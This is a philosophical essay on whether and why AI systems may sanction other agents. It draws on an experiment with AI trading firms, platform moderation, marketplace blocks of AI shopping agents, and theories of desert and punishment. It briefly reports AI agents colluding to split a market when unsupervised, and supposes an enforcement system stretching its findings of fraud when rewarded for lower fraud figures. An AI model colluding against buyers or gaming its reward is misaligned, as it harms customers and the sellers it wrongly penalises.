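# On What Grounds Should AI Systems Impose Sanctions on Other Agents?

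## What is a sanction, and where do AI systems impose one?

A sanction is a burden that someone imposes on an agent because they judge that it has broken a rule. Courts, employers and clubs impose sanctions on people. Software now imposes them too, by closing social media accounts and, in experimental markets, by fining other software. Some of its targets are AI agents, which are programs (today mostly built on large language models) that carry out tasks for a person or organisation, called the agent's principal. Philosophers have long disagreed about what entitles anyone to deliberately burden a wrongdoer. When an AI system is the enforcer, we must also ask who gave it the job, and whether the philosophers' answers still apply if the wrongdoer is also a program.

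*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two AI agents act as firms in a market. Each round, both firms decide how much of two goods to produce, and the price of each good falls as total output rises. The firms earn more if they split the market, one good each, and without supervision they often do. In the supervised version, a rule requires each firm to choose its quantities independently. When the public market figures suggest a breach, the market's software warns the firm. If the pattern continues, the software fines the firm and, as a last resort, suspends it. Warnings and suspensions lapse with time, and a fined firm can work its way back to good standing.

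Enforcement here involves four tasks: making the rule, detecting a breach, judging it, and carrying out the penalty. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, in a public file that lists every standing a firm can have and every permitted move between standings. Software does the rest. One component, the Oracle, scans the market data, opens a case and marks it as a probable violation. A "policy program" then picks the response that fits the evidence and the firm's current standing. A third component, the Controller, checks that the file allows the step, applies it and logs it, with very little discretion. The judging is rather limited, since the policy program just matches a response to the case and the firm gets no chance to explain itself at any point in the published sequence.

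Other arrangements divide the tasks differently. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the judging by difficulty. AI overseers would watch a market in real time and enforce its simple rules, automated adjudicators could put a temporary hold on an account while they gather data, and human experts would review only the complex, novel or high-stakes cases. On large online platforms, the company makes the rule, whether a person or a machine applies it. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms and did not concern content that someone had reported as illegal. So "an AI punished me" can describe quite different roles for the AI, and an AI that carries out a human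 verdict needs much less justification than one that reaches the verdict itself.

### Sanction and punishment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001, revised 2026) gives the usual conditions for punishment by a state. The punisher must impose something intended to be burdensome on a supposed offender for the supposed offence, and must claim the authority to do so. The burden must also express condemnation of the act.

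The condition about intention excludes taxes. A tax takes people's money, but the tax office would be glad if nobody minded. A rough test is whether the enforcer would think the measure had failed if the target didn't care about it. The word "supposed" allows for mistakes by enforcers, since an innocent person who serves a sentence has still been punished. Mistakes are fairly common on platforms. According to the European Commission, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users in the EU appealed internally.

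Punishments and what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called mere penalties are both sanctions, but only punishment expresses condemnation. A parking ticket is meant to hurt a little, and it may deter, but hardly anyone thinks it expresses society's condemnation of the driver. The trading firm's fine meets most of the conditions for punishment. The burden is deliberate, since the researchers set out to make collusion cost more than it earns. There is also a rule, a suspected breach, and an institution that claims the right to respond. But it is doubtful that anyone condemns the firm. It receives a notice of its status and some guidance on how to recover, so the fine looks a lot like a parking ticket.

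Camille Hanson ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram, with nearly a million followers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta flagged her accounts for deletion in March 2026 over "fraud and deception" and rejected an appeal a week later. Accusing someone of fraud condemns them, whatever the company means by it, and Constantin presents the accusation as false.

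Some researchers define "sanction" far more broadly. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) counts any utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval, including praise and a raised eyebrow. This definition suits the paper's aim of explaining how norms arise among strangers. It is too broad for asking what justifies a sanction, because it covers minor reactions that people rarely owe anyone a justification for.

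### What is not a sanction

Several other measures burden an agent, or stop it from doing what it wants, without being sanctions.

Compensation is meant to make up for the victim's loss, so it would still serve its purpose if an insurer paid it, whereas a penalty would have little point if an insurer covered it. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulated market of 18 agents that separates penalties from compensation. When an adjudicator upholds a complaint, the defendant pays a penalty of 5 units and the victim receives 3 in compensation.

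A price is what an agent pays for something it is allowed to do. An agent that buys extra computing time has done nothing wrong, and the seller hopes it will buy more. An agent that pays a fine has still broken a rule. In practice, a fine can work like a price, because a profit-seeking agent will treat a small enough fine as a running cost.

Self-defence responds to an ongoing threat and should stop when the threat stops. Tomašev and colleagues want automated safeguards that can freeze a malfunctioning agent before its errors spread through a market. Such an agent may have broken no rule, and its owner may be blameless. If the operator kept the agent frozen for another week after the repair to teach the owner a lesson, the freeze would become a sanction.

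Refusing to deal is harder to separate from imposing a sanction. In November 2026 eBay began to block some outside AI agents, including Meta's assistant Muse. Apetrei (2026) reports in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse* that eBay's user agreement already prohibited "buy-for-me" agents and bots that place orders without human review. But the user whose complaint brought the block to light had only asked Muse for a daily digest of watches on sale. On those facts, eBay seems more like a business choosing whom to deal with than one punishing a breach. Amazon's earlier block is closer to a sanction. Kitson (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* that the block came after Meta refused to stop Muse from being used on the site, and that shoppers who tried to use it received an automatic message about "unauthorised" access. With that word,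 Amazon alleged a wrong. Whether a refusal to deal is a sanction depends largely on whether the excluded party had some claim to access and whether it was excluded because of what it did.

Finally, an enforcer can make the breach impossible, or at least much harder. For example, a trading system can reject every order above a limit, which leaves no oversized orders to punish. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call hard limits of this kind "regimentation", a term from earlier research on multi-agent systems, and use "enforcement" only for monitoring backed by sanctions. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) similarly distinguishes penalties that follow a detected breach from market designs that work beforehand. In one of its examples, the European Commission found that container shipping lines were signalling future price rises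 to each other through public announcements, and it made them stop publishing such announcements instead of fining them. But a limit binds honest agents as well as dishonest ones, and Idowu and colleagues note that restricting communication among AI agents also hinders legitimate cooperation.

The same act can be both a penalty and a preventive measure. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain jointly, answers violations with warnings, then rate limits, suspended privileges, and eventually a ban. These may prompt an attentive operator to fix the agent. If the agent keeps no memory between sessions and its operator does not respond, a suspension only contains the damage. It is still a sanction because it follows a violation, but it is not a punishment because it is not meant to be felt.

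### Where AI systems impose sanctions now

Most automated enforcement, by volume, takes place on online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report their moderation decisions, and the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* recorded 3.8 billion of them over 180 days in 2026, 43% of them fully automated. Those figures overstate the number of sanctions, because the most common measures were disabling access to content and removing it, and taking down a listing for an unsafe product is closer to prevention than to a penalty on the seller. Suspending an account is more clearly a sanction. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would take over more of its enforcement during the next few years. It promised that people would keep a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.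 Constantin describes the same change as handing appeals to AI too, and reports that more than 60,000 users have signed a petition that asks for human review, among other things. Meta replies that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff, and that the five bans journalists asked it about came from older tools.

Penalties among AI agents are still mostly experimental or proposed. Idowu and colleagues sort them into three kinds: a lower score or reward, the loss of a capability such as a communication channel or a software tool, and temporary or permanent exclusion from the market. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents deposit computing resources as a bond, which they forfeit if they violate a contract or lose their certification. It also suggests holding an agent's pay in escrow until someone has verified the work.

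Reputation scores are hard to classify. A rating that records late deliveries only informs the next customer, but it becomes a sanction once a platform lowers it because of a breach and directs valuable business to other agents, as with the trust scores that Idowu and colleagues describe. In both cases, the rating affects an agent only while the agent needs to keep the same name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that where anyone can register an agent without proving who they are, the controller can easily abandon one with a bad record and start another.

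That is one reason to ask who bears the burden. A person who loses an account may lose a livelihood. A company passes a fine on to its owners, so courts sometimes sanction individuals as well. Idowu and colleagues describe a case in which two Sydney waste firms fixed prices. An Australian court fined the firms AU$30 million and AU$3.5 million, and it also fined their former chief executives and banned them from managing corporations for five years. With an AI agent, the burden usually falls on the principal, who loses money or the use of a tool. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes this explicit in a scheme where other parties narrow the standing of an agent that commits a breach and restore it after a remedy. The scheme traces the effect to the legal person behind the agent. The burden can also miss its intended target. Amazon's dispute was with Meta, but the block affected Amazon's shoppers.

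### Grounds, and a game about why enforcement is needed

Four kinds of ground are on offer for imposing such burdens.

- Desert: the target merits the burden for what it did, whatever comes of imposing it.
- Effects: the sanction prevents more harm than it causes, and nothing milder would do as well.
- Protection without blame: an enforcer may restrain a dangerous agent much as a health authority may quarantine a carrier, with no claim that the agent deserves to suffer.
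- Delegated authority: the enforcer may act because someone entitled to impose the sanction gave it the task.

These justifications need not compete on every question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated the question of why to have a system of punishment from the questions of whom to punish and how severely. Someone might want penalties in a market because they deter, and still insist that only an agent that broke the rule should receive one. All the justifications may also fail, since abolitionists argue that nothing justifies legal punishment. The literature is mostly about states, and the entry expresses doubt that a justification of legal punishment would settle the matter for families or workplaces. The same doubt applies to a marketplace run by a company.

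The ground in effects relies on the idea that groups do badly without enforcement, which economists illustrate with the public goods game. Four players hold 20 tokens each, and each decides how many to put into a common pool. Every token in the pool pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whether they contributed or not. If all four contribute everything, the pool holds 80 tokens and each player ends with 32. If one player contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, the pool holds 60 and pays 24 to each player, so the one who withheld ends with 44. A contributed token is worth 1.6 to the group but returns only 0.4 to its owner, so keeping it leaves the owner 0.6 better off whatever the others do. Four players who care only about their own tokens will therefore contribute nothing and end with 20 each, though every one of them would prefer 32.

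Costly punishment lets players spend their own tokens to reduce someone else's. In one version of the simulated market in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, each unit spent takes 3 from the target. At that rate, if the three contributors spend 2 each, the player who withheld loses 18 and drops from 44 to 26. Contributing would have brought 32, so a player who expects the punishment contributes.

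But punishing costs each punisher 2 tokens, taking them from 24 to 22, and any one of them could have kept those tokens and left the punishing to the others. With only two punishing, the withholder loses 12 and ends on 32, exactly what contributing would have earned, so the threat no longer gives a selfish player any reason to contribute. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which everyone gains from enforcement but each prefers that someone else pay for it. Repeating the game only partly solves it. If punishment gets the withholder to contribute, every contributor's income rises from 24 to 32 in the next round, including that of a contributor who spent nothing on punishment.

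One way to reduce the problem is to make sanctions easy to impose. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the case of Cephu, an accomplished hunter whose band sanctioned him until he rejoined it. The band did this in the course of ordinary dealings, so even its lowest-ranking members could take part. Another way is to pay people whose complaints succeed. In the version of the simulated market that has an adjudicator, filing a complaint costs 1 unit and a successful complainant receives 3, while a false or invalid complaint costs the filer a further 2. A third is to have a central enforcer take over enforcement at the operator's expense. An AI system that checks every transaction for very little money is attractive for this reason, though the members then depend on whoever runs it.

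The game doesn't specify whether what the players contribute to is worth having. Idowu and colleagues say that a stable cartel needs, among other conditions, a credible way to punish members who break the agreement. If one of the two firms in the experimental market punished the other for abandoning their split, it would be solving a public goods problem for both firms at the buyers' expense.

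## Can a wrongdoer's desert justify a sanction?

A cartel may enforce its agreement effectively by punishing a member for cutting prices, but few outsiders would say the member deserves it. Retributivists think desert matters more than how well the punishment works. In their view, what an agent deserves for its conduct bears on whether anyone may punish it, whatever the punishment's consequences.

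Retributivism contains two claims, and a person can accept one without the other. The negative claim is that nobody may punish the innocent, or punish the guilty more than they deserve. The positive claim is that desert is itself a reason to punish. In *Retributivism*, the legal philosopher Michael Moore defends the strongest form of the positive claim. He holds that desert is enough to justify punishment, and that it gives the state a duty to punish as well as a right, even if every victim would prefer mercy. Someone who accepts only the negative claim needs another reason to punish, such as deterrence, and treats desert as a limit on punishment.

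The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) describes a case that separates the two claims. A judge is sentencing a rapist whom illness has left unable to offend again. The judge could let him live comfortably on a tropical island, provided that he regularly puts on prison clothes for videos that convince the public he is doing hard time. The videos would help to deter others. The negative claim doesn't rule out the island, since the man gets no more than he deserves. Anyone who thinks he should get a harsher sentence anyway is relying on the positive claim. An online marketplace would face a similar case if it could announce a fine on a fraudulent seller who was retiring anyway, then secretly return the money.

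### Kant's argument from respect

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant starts from the principle that nobody may treat a human being merely as a means to someone else's purposes. A court that jailed a man only because his example would frighten others would violate this principle. It must therefore find him punishable before it considers what use his punishment could be. Duindam's *How can punishment be justified?* gives the example of Cecile, whom the public wrongly believes guilty of a horrendous crime. Kant's principle rules out punishing her, even though doing so would deter real criminals and calm the public.

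Kant argues that an offender should suffer a harm equal to the one he inflicted, though not literally the same harm. A rich nobleman who insulted a commoner could keep insulting people if he only had to pay a fine, so a court should make him apologise in public and kiss his victim's hand. Kant also forbids reducing a punishment in exchange for a benefit. If a condemned prisoner offers to undergo dangerous medical experiments in return for his life, the court must refuse, however much the doctors would learn. And if an island people decided to disband and scatter across the world, they would first have to execute the last murderer in their prison.

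The principle about means gives a strong reason never to punish Cecile, but no reason to execute the murderer or punish him at all. If the islanders sailed away and left him behind with the keys, they would not be using him for anything.

Kant's best reply is again equality. If the islanders executed earlier murderers, sparing this one treats equal wrongs unequally. Duindam compares this to giving a student who threw a paper together in an hour the same grade as a classmate who worked for weeks. That is a good complaint against an institution that punishes some people and spares others, but a society that punished no murderers would also treat them equally. Kant adds that the islanders would share in the blood guilt, but even Moore thinks such metaphors only repeat that wrongdoers deserve punishment. Rosebury (2011) points out in *Moore’s Moral Facts and the Gap in the Retributive Theory*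 that Kant himself conceded that reason cannot prove a necessary link between moral badness and suffering.

### Moore's argument from particular cases

Moore tries to support the positive claim with our reactions to particular crimes. His main case comes from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An eight-year-old boy accidentally hurts a nobleman's dog, and the nobleman sets the whole pack on the boy and makes his mother watch. Moore then removes every practical reason to punish. For example, he asks us to suppose that the society is about to dissolve, leaving nobody to deter. He expects us to think that the nobleman should suffer anyway.

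Philosophical Disquisitions' *Moore on Justifying Retributivism (Part Two)* (2011) sets out the reasoning in steps. We may accept whatever moral principles best account for our judgements about particular cases. The principle that best accounts for this judgement is that punishing the guilty is good in itself, so we may accept it. Moore also argues from his own case. He hopes that if he had committed a terrible crime, he would feel "guilty unto death" and welcome punishment, and he thinks it condescending to hold other people to a lower standard.

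Rosebury replies that the nobleman's responsibility for his act doesn't by itself show that other people should make him suffer. That conclusion needs a further premise, which Moore draws from our emotions. Rosebury shares the urge to shoot the nobleman, but asks how anyone could tell a reliable emotion from a lynch mob's. Someone who hallucinates a car knows that the perception would be true if a car were there. But a lynch mob may have every ordinary fact right, and then it is hard to say what further fact would show that hanging the man is improper. Rosebury also suspects that the urge depends on being at the scene of the crime. People who would have shot the nobleman on the spot may well hesitate once he is in the dock and at their mercy, and ask what purpose his suffering would serve.

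Moore reasonably answers that emotions are a fallible guide, to be checked against each other and against whether a good person would feel them. He also points out in *Retributivism* that every ethical theory has to take something as good in itself. A utilitarian who has shown that a practice produces the most welfare has no further proof that welfare is good, so it is unfair to demand a similar proof from the retributivist alone.

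This answer puts the two theories on the same footing, but their starting points aren't equally secure. Almost everyone agrees that undeserved suffering is bad, while careful thinkers disagree about whether deserved suffering is good. Francis Hutcheson, a founder of moral sense theory, thought that when we are calm we take no joy in anyone's misery unless greater happiness requires it. Jeffrie Murphy defended retributivism for years but later suspected, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a kinder and less angry man would have found it less appealing.

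The argument also covers fewer cases than its examples suggest. Moore thinks that it justifies lighter punishments for lesser wrongs, but that it does not apply to acts that are illegal without being wrong. Many of the rules that AI systems enforce prohibit acts of this second kind. A shopper whose software agent places an order without human review may have broken a marketplace's terms, but the breach is at most a very small moral wrong. Our horror at the nobleman gives us no reason to think that the shopper deserves punishment.

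### Morris's argument from fair play

Herbert Morris, whose 1968 article helped to revive retributivism, defended it without appealing to atrocities. He argued that common rules benefit everyone, but only because most people restrain themselves. An offender enjoys the benefit but "renounces a burden which others have voluntarily assumed", gaining an unfair advantage that punishment takes away.

The public goods game fits this description almost perfectly. The player who keeps every token profits from the restraint of the three who contribute, and those three can object to that even if a penalty would change nobody's future behaviour.

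The usual objection to the unfair-advantage theory is that it misdescribes serious crime. Murder is wrong because of what the murderer does to the victim, and it seems bizarre to say that he has taken an unfair advantage of everyone who refrained from murder. Most people had no wish to kill anyone, so it isn't clear what they gave up. The theory also ranks crimes wrongly, since a fraud can bring a much larger advantage than an assault, though we usually consider the assault worse. Defenders have revised the theory so that the benefit is life in a secure society and the wrong is refusing to carry one's share of the burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this revision deals with the point about people who never wanted to kill, but the revised theory still treats murder as a kind of shirking.

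The objection is much weaker for market offences. If every seller must pay a deposit and one avoids it with a forged receipt, the unfair advantage is most of what makes the act wrong. So Morris's argument is strongest, and Moore's weakest, for the kind of rule that AI systems usually enforce.

The theory still has two problems there. First, the theory doesn't determine how large the penalty should be. In the game, the player who withheld gained 12 tokens compared with contributing, finished 20 ahead of each of the others, and left them with 24 fewer in total, and the penalty could be set to match any of these numbers. Second, a cartel could use the same argument against a firm that breaks a price-fixing agreement, since that firm also profits from its partners' restraint. Morris can answer that he begins from rules that benefit society as a whole, whereas a cartel's gains come from its customers.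 But then an enforcer who appeals to fair play must first show that the rule is worth having, and a record of who broke it can't establish that.

### How much of retributivism survives

The negative claim is easier to defend than the positive one. Even people who find Moore's intuition barbaric usually agree that nobody should punish Cecile. That favours a mixed theory like Hart's, in which punishment aims at good effects within the limits of justice. Moore objects that this division is arbitrary, because if desert is a good enough reason for a judge to punish one offender, it should also be a good enough reason to have a system that punishes people like him. A defender of the mixed theory can reply that desert is not the judge's only reason.

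It may be hard to treat desert as a limit on punishment without also treating it as a reason to punish. If someone deserves at most a year in prison, they seem to deserve the year, which gives at least some reason to impose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests avoiding this by dropping the word "deserve" and saying that wrongdoers forfeit part of their right against punishment. But we then need to explain why people who commit worse wrongs forfeit more, which is hard to do without appealing to what those wrongs merit. An enforcer that uses desert only as a limit therefore still depends on someone's judgement of what each offence deserves.

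Those who accept the positive claim have to weigh it against the drawbacks of punishment, including expense, mistaken convictions, abuse of power and harm to offenders' families. According to the same entry, it is implausible that desert alone could outweigh these when a society is deciding whether to have prisons at all. Once the system is running, one more deserved punishment is much easier to justify, which should worry anyone building automated enforcement. Moore is willing in principle to count any immoral conduct, "no matter how slight", as eligible for punishment, though he accepts that tolerance and personal autonomy may outweigh the case for punishing minor wrongs. When enforcement requires human staff, the expense also discourages punishment for trifles. Software removes most of that expense, so tolerance alone would have to prevent such punishments.

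### What a retributive enforcer has to find out

All three arguments assume that people can deserve things, which free-will sceptics deny. If people can deserve things, an enforcer has to establish what the target did, with what intention, and whether the target has an excuse. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, observes that advanced legal systems generally don't hold people liable for serious crimes if they were unconscious or were mistaken about what their movements would cause. The enforcer also has to consider mitigating factors, which reduce blame without removing it.

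Suppose two people sell phone chargers through the same online marketplace. On Monday, each takes payment for 200 chargers due by Friday, and neither delivers. The first seller never had any chargers and meant to keep the money. The second had ordered them from a supplier that went out of business on Wednesday. The marketplace's transaction log is identical for both sellers, showing an order accepted, payment received and nothing shipped by the deadline.

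To treat these sellers as they deserve, an enforcer has to find out what each of them believed on Monday. It has to check whether the second seller really had a contract with the supplier, and whether she had already heard that the supplier was in trouble. If she had, she took a risk with the buyer's money and is partly to blame. It also matters when she learned of the collapse, and whether she then told the buyer or kept quiet and went on accepting orders. Orders that she took on Thursday, knowing that she couldn't fill them, start to look like the first seller's fraud. To establish all this, the enforcer has to examine invoices, private messages and bank records, and question the supplier. It also needs the sellers' own explanations, but it can't rely on them alone, since the fraudster will probably blame a supplier too.

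How much the enforcer needs to know also depends on which theory of blame it applies. Moore describes three. Under one, which English and American law mostly follows, blame depends on both the wrong done and the state of mind behind it. Under another, only the state of mind counts, so the first seller would be just as blameworthy if the buyer's bank had stopped the payment in time. Under the third, blame attaches to character, and acts are only evidence of it. A seller's ratings over five years would then bear directly on what she deserves, whereas under the other two theories they only help to show what probably happened this week.

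A marketplace can still refund both buyers from the sellers' accounts without any of this, because compensation doesn't depend on blame. It can also charge both sellers a late fee, if they agreed to one when they signed up, as a mere penalty that condemns nobody. The log is enough evidence for either measure, but not for banning someone for fraud. Likewise, the software that fined the two trading firms without hearing from them had grounds for, at most, something like the late fee.

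### Ranking offences and fixing amounts

Once the enforcer has the facts, it must set a penalty, which the literature divides into two tasks. Ordinal proportionality requires equal penalties for equally blameworthy offences and harsher penalties for worse ones. The legal theorist Andrew von Hirsch, whose terms these are, also wants the gaps between penalties to reflect the gaps between offences. Cardinal proportionality concerns the absolute size of the penalty. *Retributivism and Proportionality* gives the example of ten years in prison for pickpocketing, which would be wrong even in a country where every worse crime brought a longer sentence.

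Even ranking wrongs by seriousness is difficult, because there is no obvious way to combine harm and intention into a single measure. Hart asked, for example, whether negligently causing the destruction of a city is worse than deliberately wounding one policeman. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality*, people from very different backgrounds rank ordinary wrongs such as theft, assault and fraud in much the same order, and even distinguish a thief who walked into an open garage from one who broke into a locked house. Most people would also judge the charger fraudster worse than a seller who ignored warnings about her supplier, and would not penalize a seller who was simply unlucky.

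That ranking doesn't settle how long to suspend anyone. A marketplace could suspend the fraudster for two days and the careless seller for one, or ban the fraudster for life and suspend the careless seller for ten years. Both scales rank the offences correctly. The first seems far too soft and the second far too harsh, but we can't establish that by comparing the two sellers. Absolute amounts are harder to justify than rankings because they require some link between an amount of wrongdoing and an amount of burden, which are different kinds of thing.

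The oldest attempt at such a link is an eye for an eye. Taken literally, it would make a thief who stole $10 lose $10, which is too lenient. Kant thought that a thief should lose all rights to property, and accepted that this would leave the thief in something like slavery, perhaps permanently. A more promising approach is to set a few penalties by broad agreement, such as a light one for littering and a heavy one for murder, and set the rest by comparison. The resulting penalties are fairly precise, but they hold only within the jurisdiction that agreed on the first few. One marketplace could suspend a fraudster for three months and another could suspend the same fraudster for nine without either being mistaken.

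Some critics conclude that nobody can show that a punishment isn't excessive, so retributivists should want to abolish punishment. The best reply is that uncertainty is a reason to stay at the lower end of the range that seems acceptable. But the uncertainty is about more than how much to punish. Berman (2020) argues that the general agreement on proportionality is superficial, because its supporters disagree about what makes an offence serious and even about whether a penalty can be too light. Kant clearly thought it could, but someone who uses desert only as an upper limit doesn't have to agree.

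Repeat offences raise a similar dispute. Many retributivists oppose escalating penalties of the kind proposed for AI agents, because they seem to punish an offender again for the first offence. Others would punish a first offence less severely, as a concession to human weakness, and reduce that leniency with each further offence. It's doubtful that human weakness justifies leniency towards a trading program, so the case for escalating penalties against software probably has to be based on the effects of escalation.

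The same penalty also burdens people differently. A month's suspension may inconvenience someone who sells old records at weekends but ruin someone who lives off her shop. Some critics say that retributivists must therefore adjust each penalty to the suffering it causes. The usual answer is that individual adjustment would reward people for exaggerating their suffering, make penalties unpredictable and invite abuse, so penalties should be roughly right for most people, with exceptions for extreme cases.

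An AI system could help by comparing thousands of decisions and detecting when one group of sellers gets longer suspensions than another for the same conduct. But past decisions, however many there are, can't show whether the whole scale of sanctions is too harsh. People have to decide that and justify their decision to those who will be subject to it.

### Does the enforcer have to value desert?

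An enforcer can respect a limit based on desert without caring about desert. Suppose a marketplace lets enforcers suspend a seller for fraud only if they find that she meant to deceive, and for no more than six months. A clerk who thinks retributivism is nonsense can follow that rule, and so can a computer program. But the enforcer does need a good grasp of what counts as deceit or as an excuse, because the people who write the rule can't list every excuse in advance. An enforcer can understand the standard without caring about it, just as a visitor can learn what the locals consider rude without taking offence at it.

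Philosophers who see punishment as communication give one reason to want more. Antony Duff argues that punishment should convey deserved censure and try to persuade the offender to repent. Telling a seller that she is a cheat seems hollow when it comes from a system that disapproves of nothing. But a printed court judgment conveys the court's condemnation even though the document itself disapproves of nothing. A marketplace can condemn fraud through software in the same way if people there have judged that such conduct deserves condemnation and stand behind the message.

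An enforcer can always comply with a ceiling on punishment by doing nothing, but the goal of making wrongdoers suffer as they deserve would give it a reason to act. It would have some reason to search for offenders outside its remit, to oppose pardons, and to keep punishing a seller who had repaid everyone and could no longer do any harm.

Even committed retributivists have grounds to reject that goal. If the suffering itself were what mattered, an illness would serve as well as a punishment, and the enforcer would need to track each person's good and bad deeds over a whole life. The philosopher Victor Tadros points out that, on that view, if someone is already in pain, their committing a crime could improve things in one respect, because the pain would then be deserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that wrongdoers deserve punishment by someone entitled to impose it,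 not suffering as such. Kant went further and held that no one may punish out of hatred, and that we have a duty to forgive. Desert gives no reason to install vengeful preferences in an enforcer, though whether it needs them to make its threats believable is a separate question.

A ceiling on penalties protects sellers only if the findings it depends on are reliable. If a marketplace rewards its enforcement system for reducing fraud, the system may begin to find intent to deceive on increasingly weak evidence, and each suspension will still comply with the six-month rule. The second seller in the charger case would then lose her shop under a rule meant to protect her. To prevent this, the marketplace would have to set a standard of proof as well as a maximum penalty, and have someone with no stake in the fraud figures decide whether the evidence meets that standard.

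## What may an enforcer do if nobody deserves to suffer?

A marketplace might prove that a seller took payment for phone chargers she never had and meant to keep the money. Free-will sceptics could accept this and still say she doesn't deserve to suffer. They think nobody controls their actions in the way that deserving punishment requires, so no further evidence about this seller could change their answer.

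Sceptics about desert deny basic desert, a term from the philosopher Derk Pereboom. Gregg Caruso's *The Public Health-Quarantine Model* quotes Pereboom's definition. An agent who knowingly does wrong deserves blame in the basic sense if she deserves it "just because she has performed the action", and not because blaming her does any good or follows from rules that people would agree to. Much everyday talk of desert isn't about the basic kind. For example, a seller who agreed to a late fee and then shipped late deserves the fee under the rules, even if the rules exist only to get parcels delivered. Sceptics don't object to desert of this kind. Caruso, who thinks basic desert doesn't exist, isolates it by imagining an all-knowing judge who deals with people after death, when reward and punishment can have no further use. Basic desert exists if the judge ought to treat a fraudster even slightly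 worse than an honest seller.

Sceptics used to rely on determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. According to Caruso, most of them now take no view on whether determinism is true. They argue that determinism would rule out basic desert, and that random events in the brain wouldn't make it possible, since nobody controls those either. Their main opponents are compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible for what they do even if determinism is true.

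### Pereboom's four cases

Pereboom argues against compatibilism using several cases in which a Professor Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons. In every case, Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for responsibility. For example, his thinking responds to reasons, and he endorses the desires he acts on. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes the cases as follows:

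1. Neuroscientists can stimulate Plum's brain from a distance. Just before he starts to think about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. He wouldn't have done so otherwise.
2. The manipulators programmed Plum in advance to reason and act as they intended.
3. Plum grew up in an egoistic society, which gave him the same tendencies.
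4. Plum came to have those tendencies in the ordinary way, in a deterministic world with no manipulators.

Most people would say that Plum isn't responsible when the scientists press the button. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next affects responsibility. Plum gains no control over his character if the scientists do their work years earlier, or if his neighbours shape him instead, or if ordinary causes do. So if Plum isn't responsible when the scientists press the button, he isn't responsible when ordinary causes shape him either. In a deterministic world, everyone is in that last position.

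Some compatibilists agree that the manipulated Plum isn't responsible and look for a difference between him and the rest of us. Philosophers call this a soft-line reply. One suggestion is that the scientists bypassed his capacity to form his own values. That would explain why Sweet Sally, a character invented by the philosopher Alfred Mele, doesn't seem responsible either. She is one of the kindest people alive until psychologists replace her values overnight with a killer's, and the next afternoon she murders a neighbour. But the suggestion doesn't explain the same reaction to Mele's case of Ernie. The goddess Diana, who knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the world, creates a zygote so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will perform a certain act 30 years later. Diana doesn't bypass his capacity to form values, because a zygote has no such capacity.

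In another variation, an electromagnetic storm changes a woman called Natalie just as the psychologists changed Sally. Many people would excuse her too, which suggests that what excuses Ernie isn't that someone else planned his act. De Marco and Cyr report that the main worry about soft-line replies in general is that the sceptic can probably invent a victim who meets whatever condition a compatibilist proposes. Still, according to Matheson's *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (2015), one of these replies led Pereboom to weaken his argument significantly, though Matheson thinks Pereboom didn't need to.

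The hard-line reply is that Plum is responsible even when the scientists press the button. Harry Frankfurt held that an agent's freedom depends on his mental state when he chooses, not on what caused it. That is hard to accept about Plum, but Michael McKenna makes it easier by going through the cases in reverse, starting with the ordinary Plum. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, and so should be undecided. If Pereboom is right that the differences between the cases don't matter, the same person should be undecided about Plum when the scientists press the button.

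McKenna's reversal is fair, since we can argue from either end of a chain of similar cases. But most people are surer that the button excuses Plum than of anything about determinism, so Pereboom's direction is probably more persuasive. And even if McKenna is right, he has only shown that we should be undecided, which is a weak basis for making someone suffer.

### Strawson's regress

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, gives an argument that works whether or not determinism is true.

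1. When you act for a reason, you do what you do because of the way you are mentally.
2. So true responsibility for an action requires true responsibility for your own character, or at least for the crucial parts of it.
3. To be truly responsible for the way you are, you must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
4. But to make that choice, you must already have had some values or preferences to choose by.
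5. To be truly responsible for the choice, you must have chosen those values too, in the light of still earlier ones, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Strawson accepts that people can change. A fraudster can resolve to become honest, but whether she tries, and how far she succeeds, depends on what she was already like. If chance also plays a part, she is merely lucky or unlucky. Strawson concludes that punishing people for their actions is ultimately no more just than punishing them for the colour of their hair.

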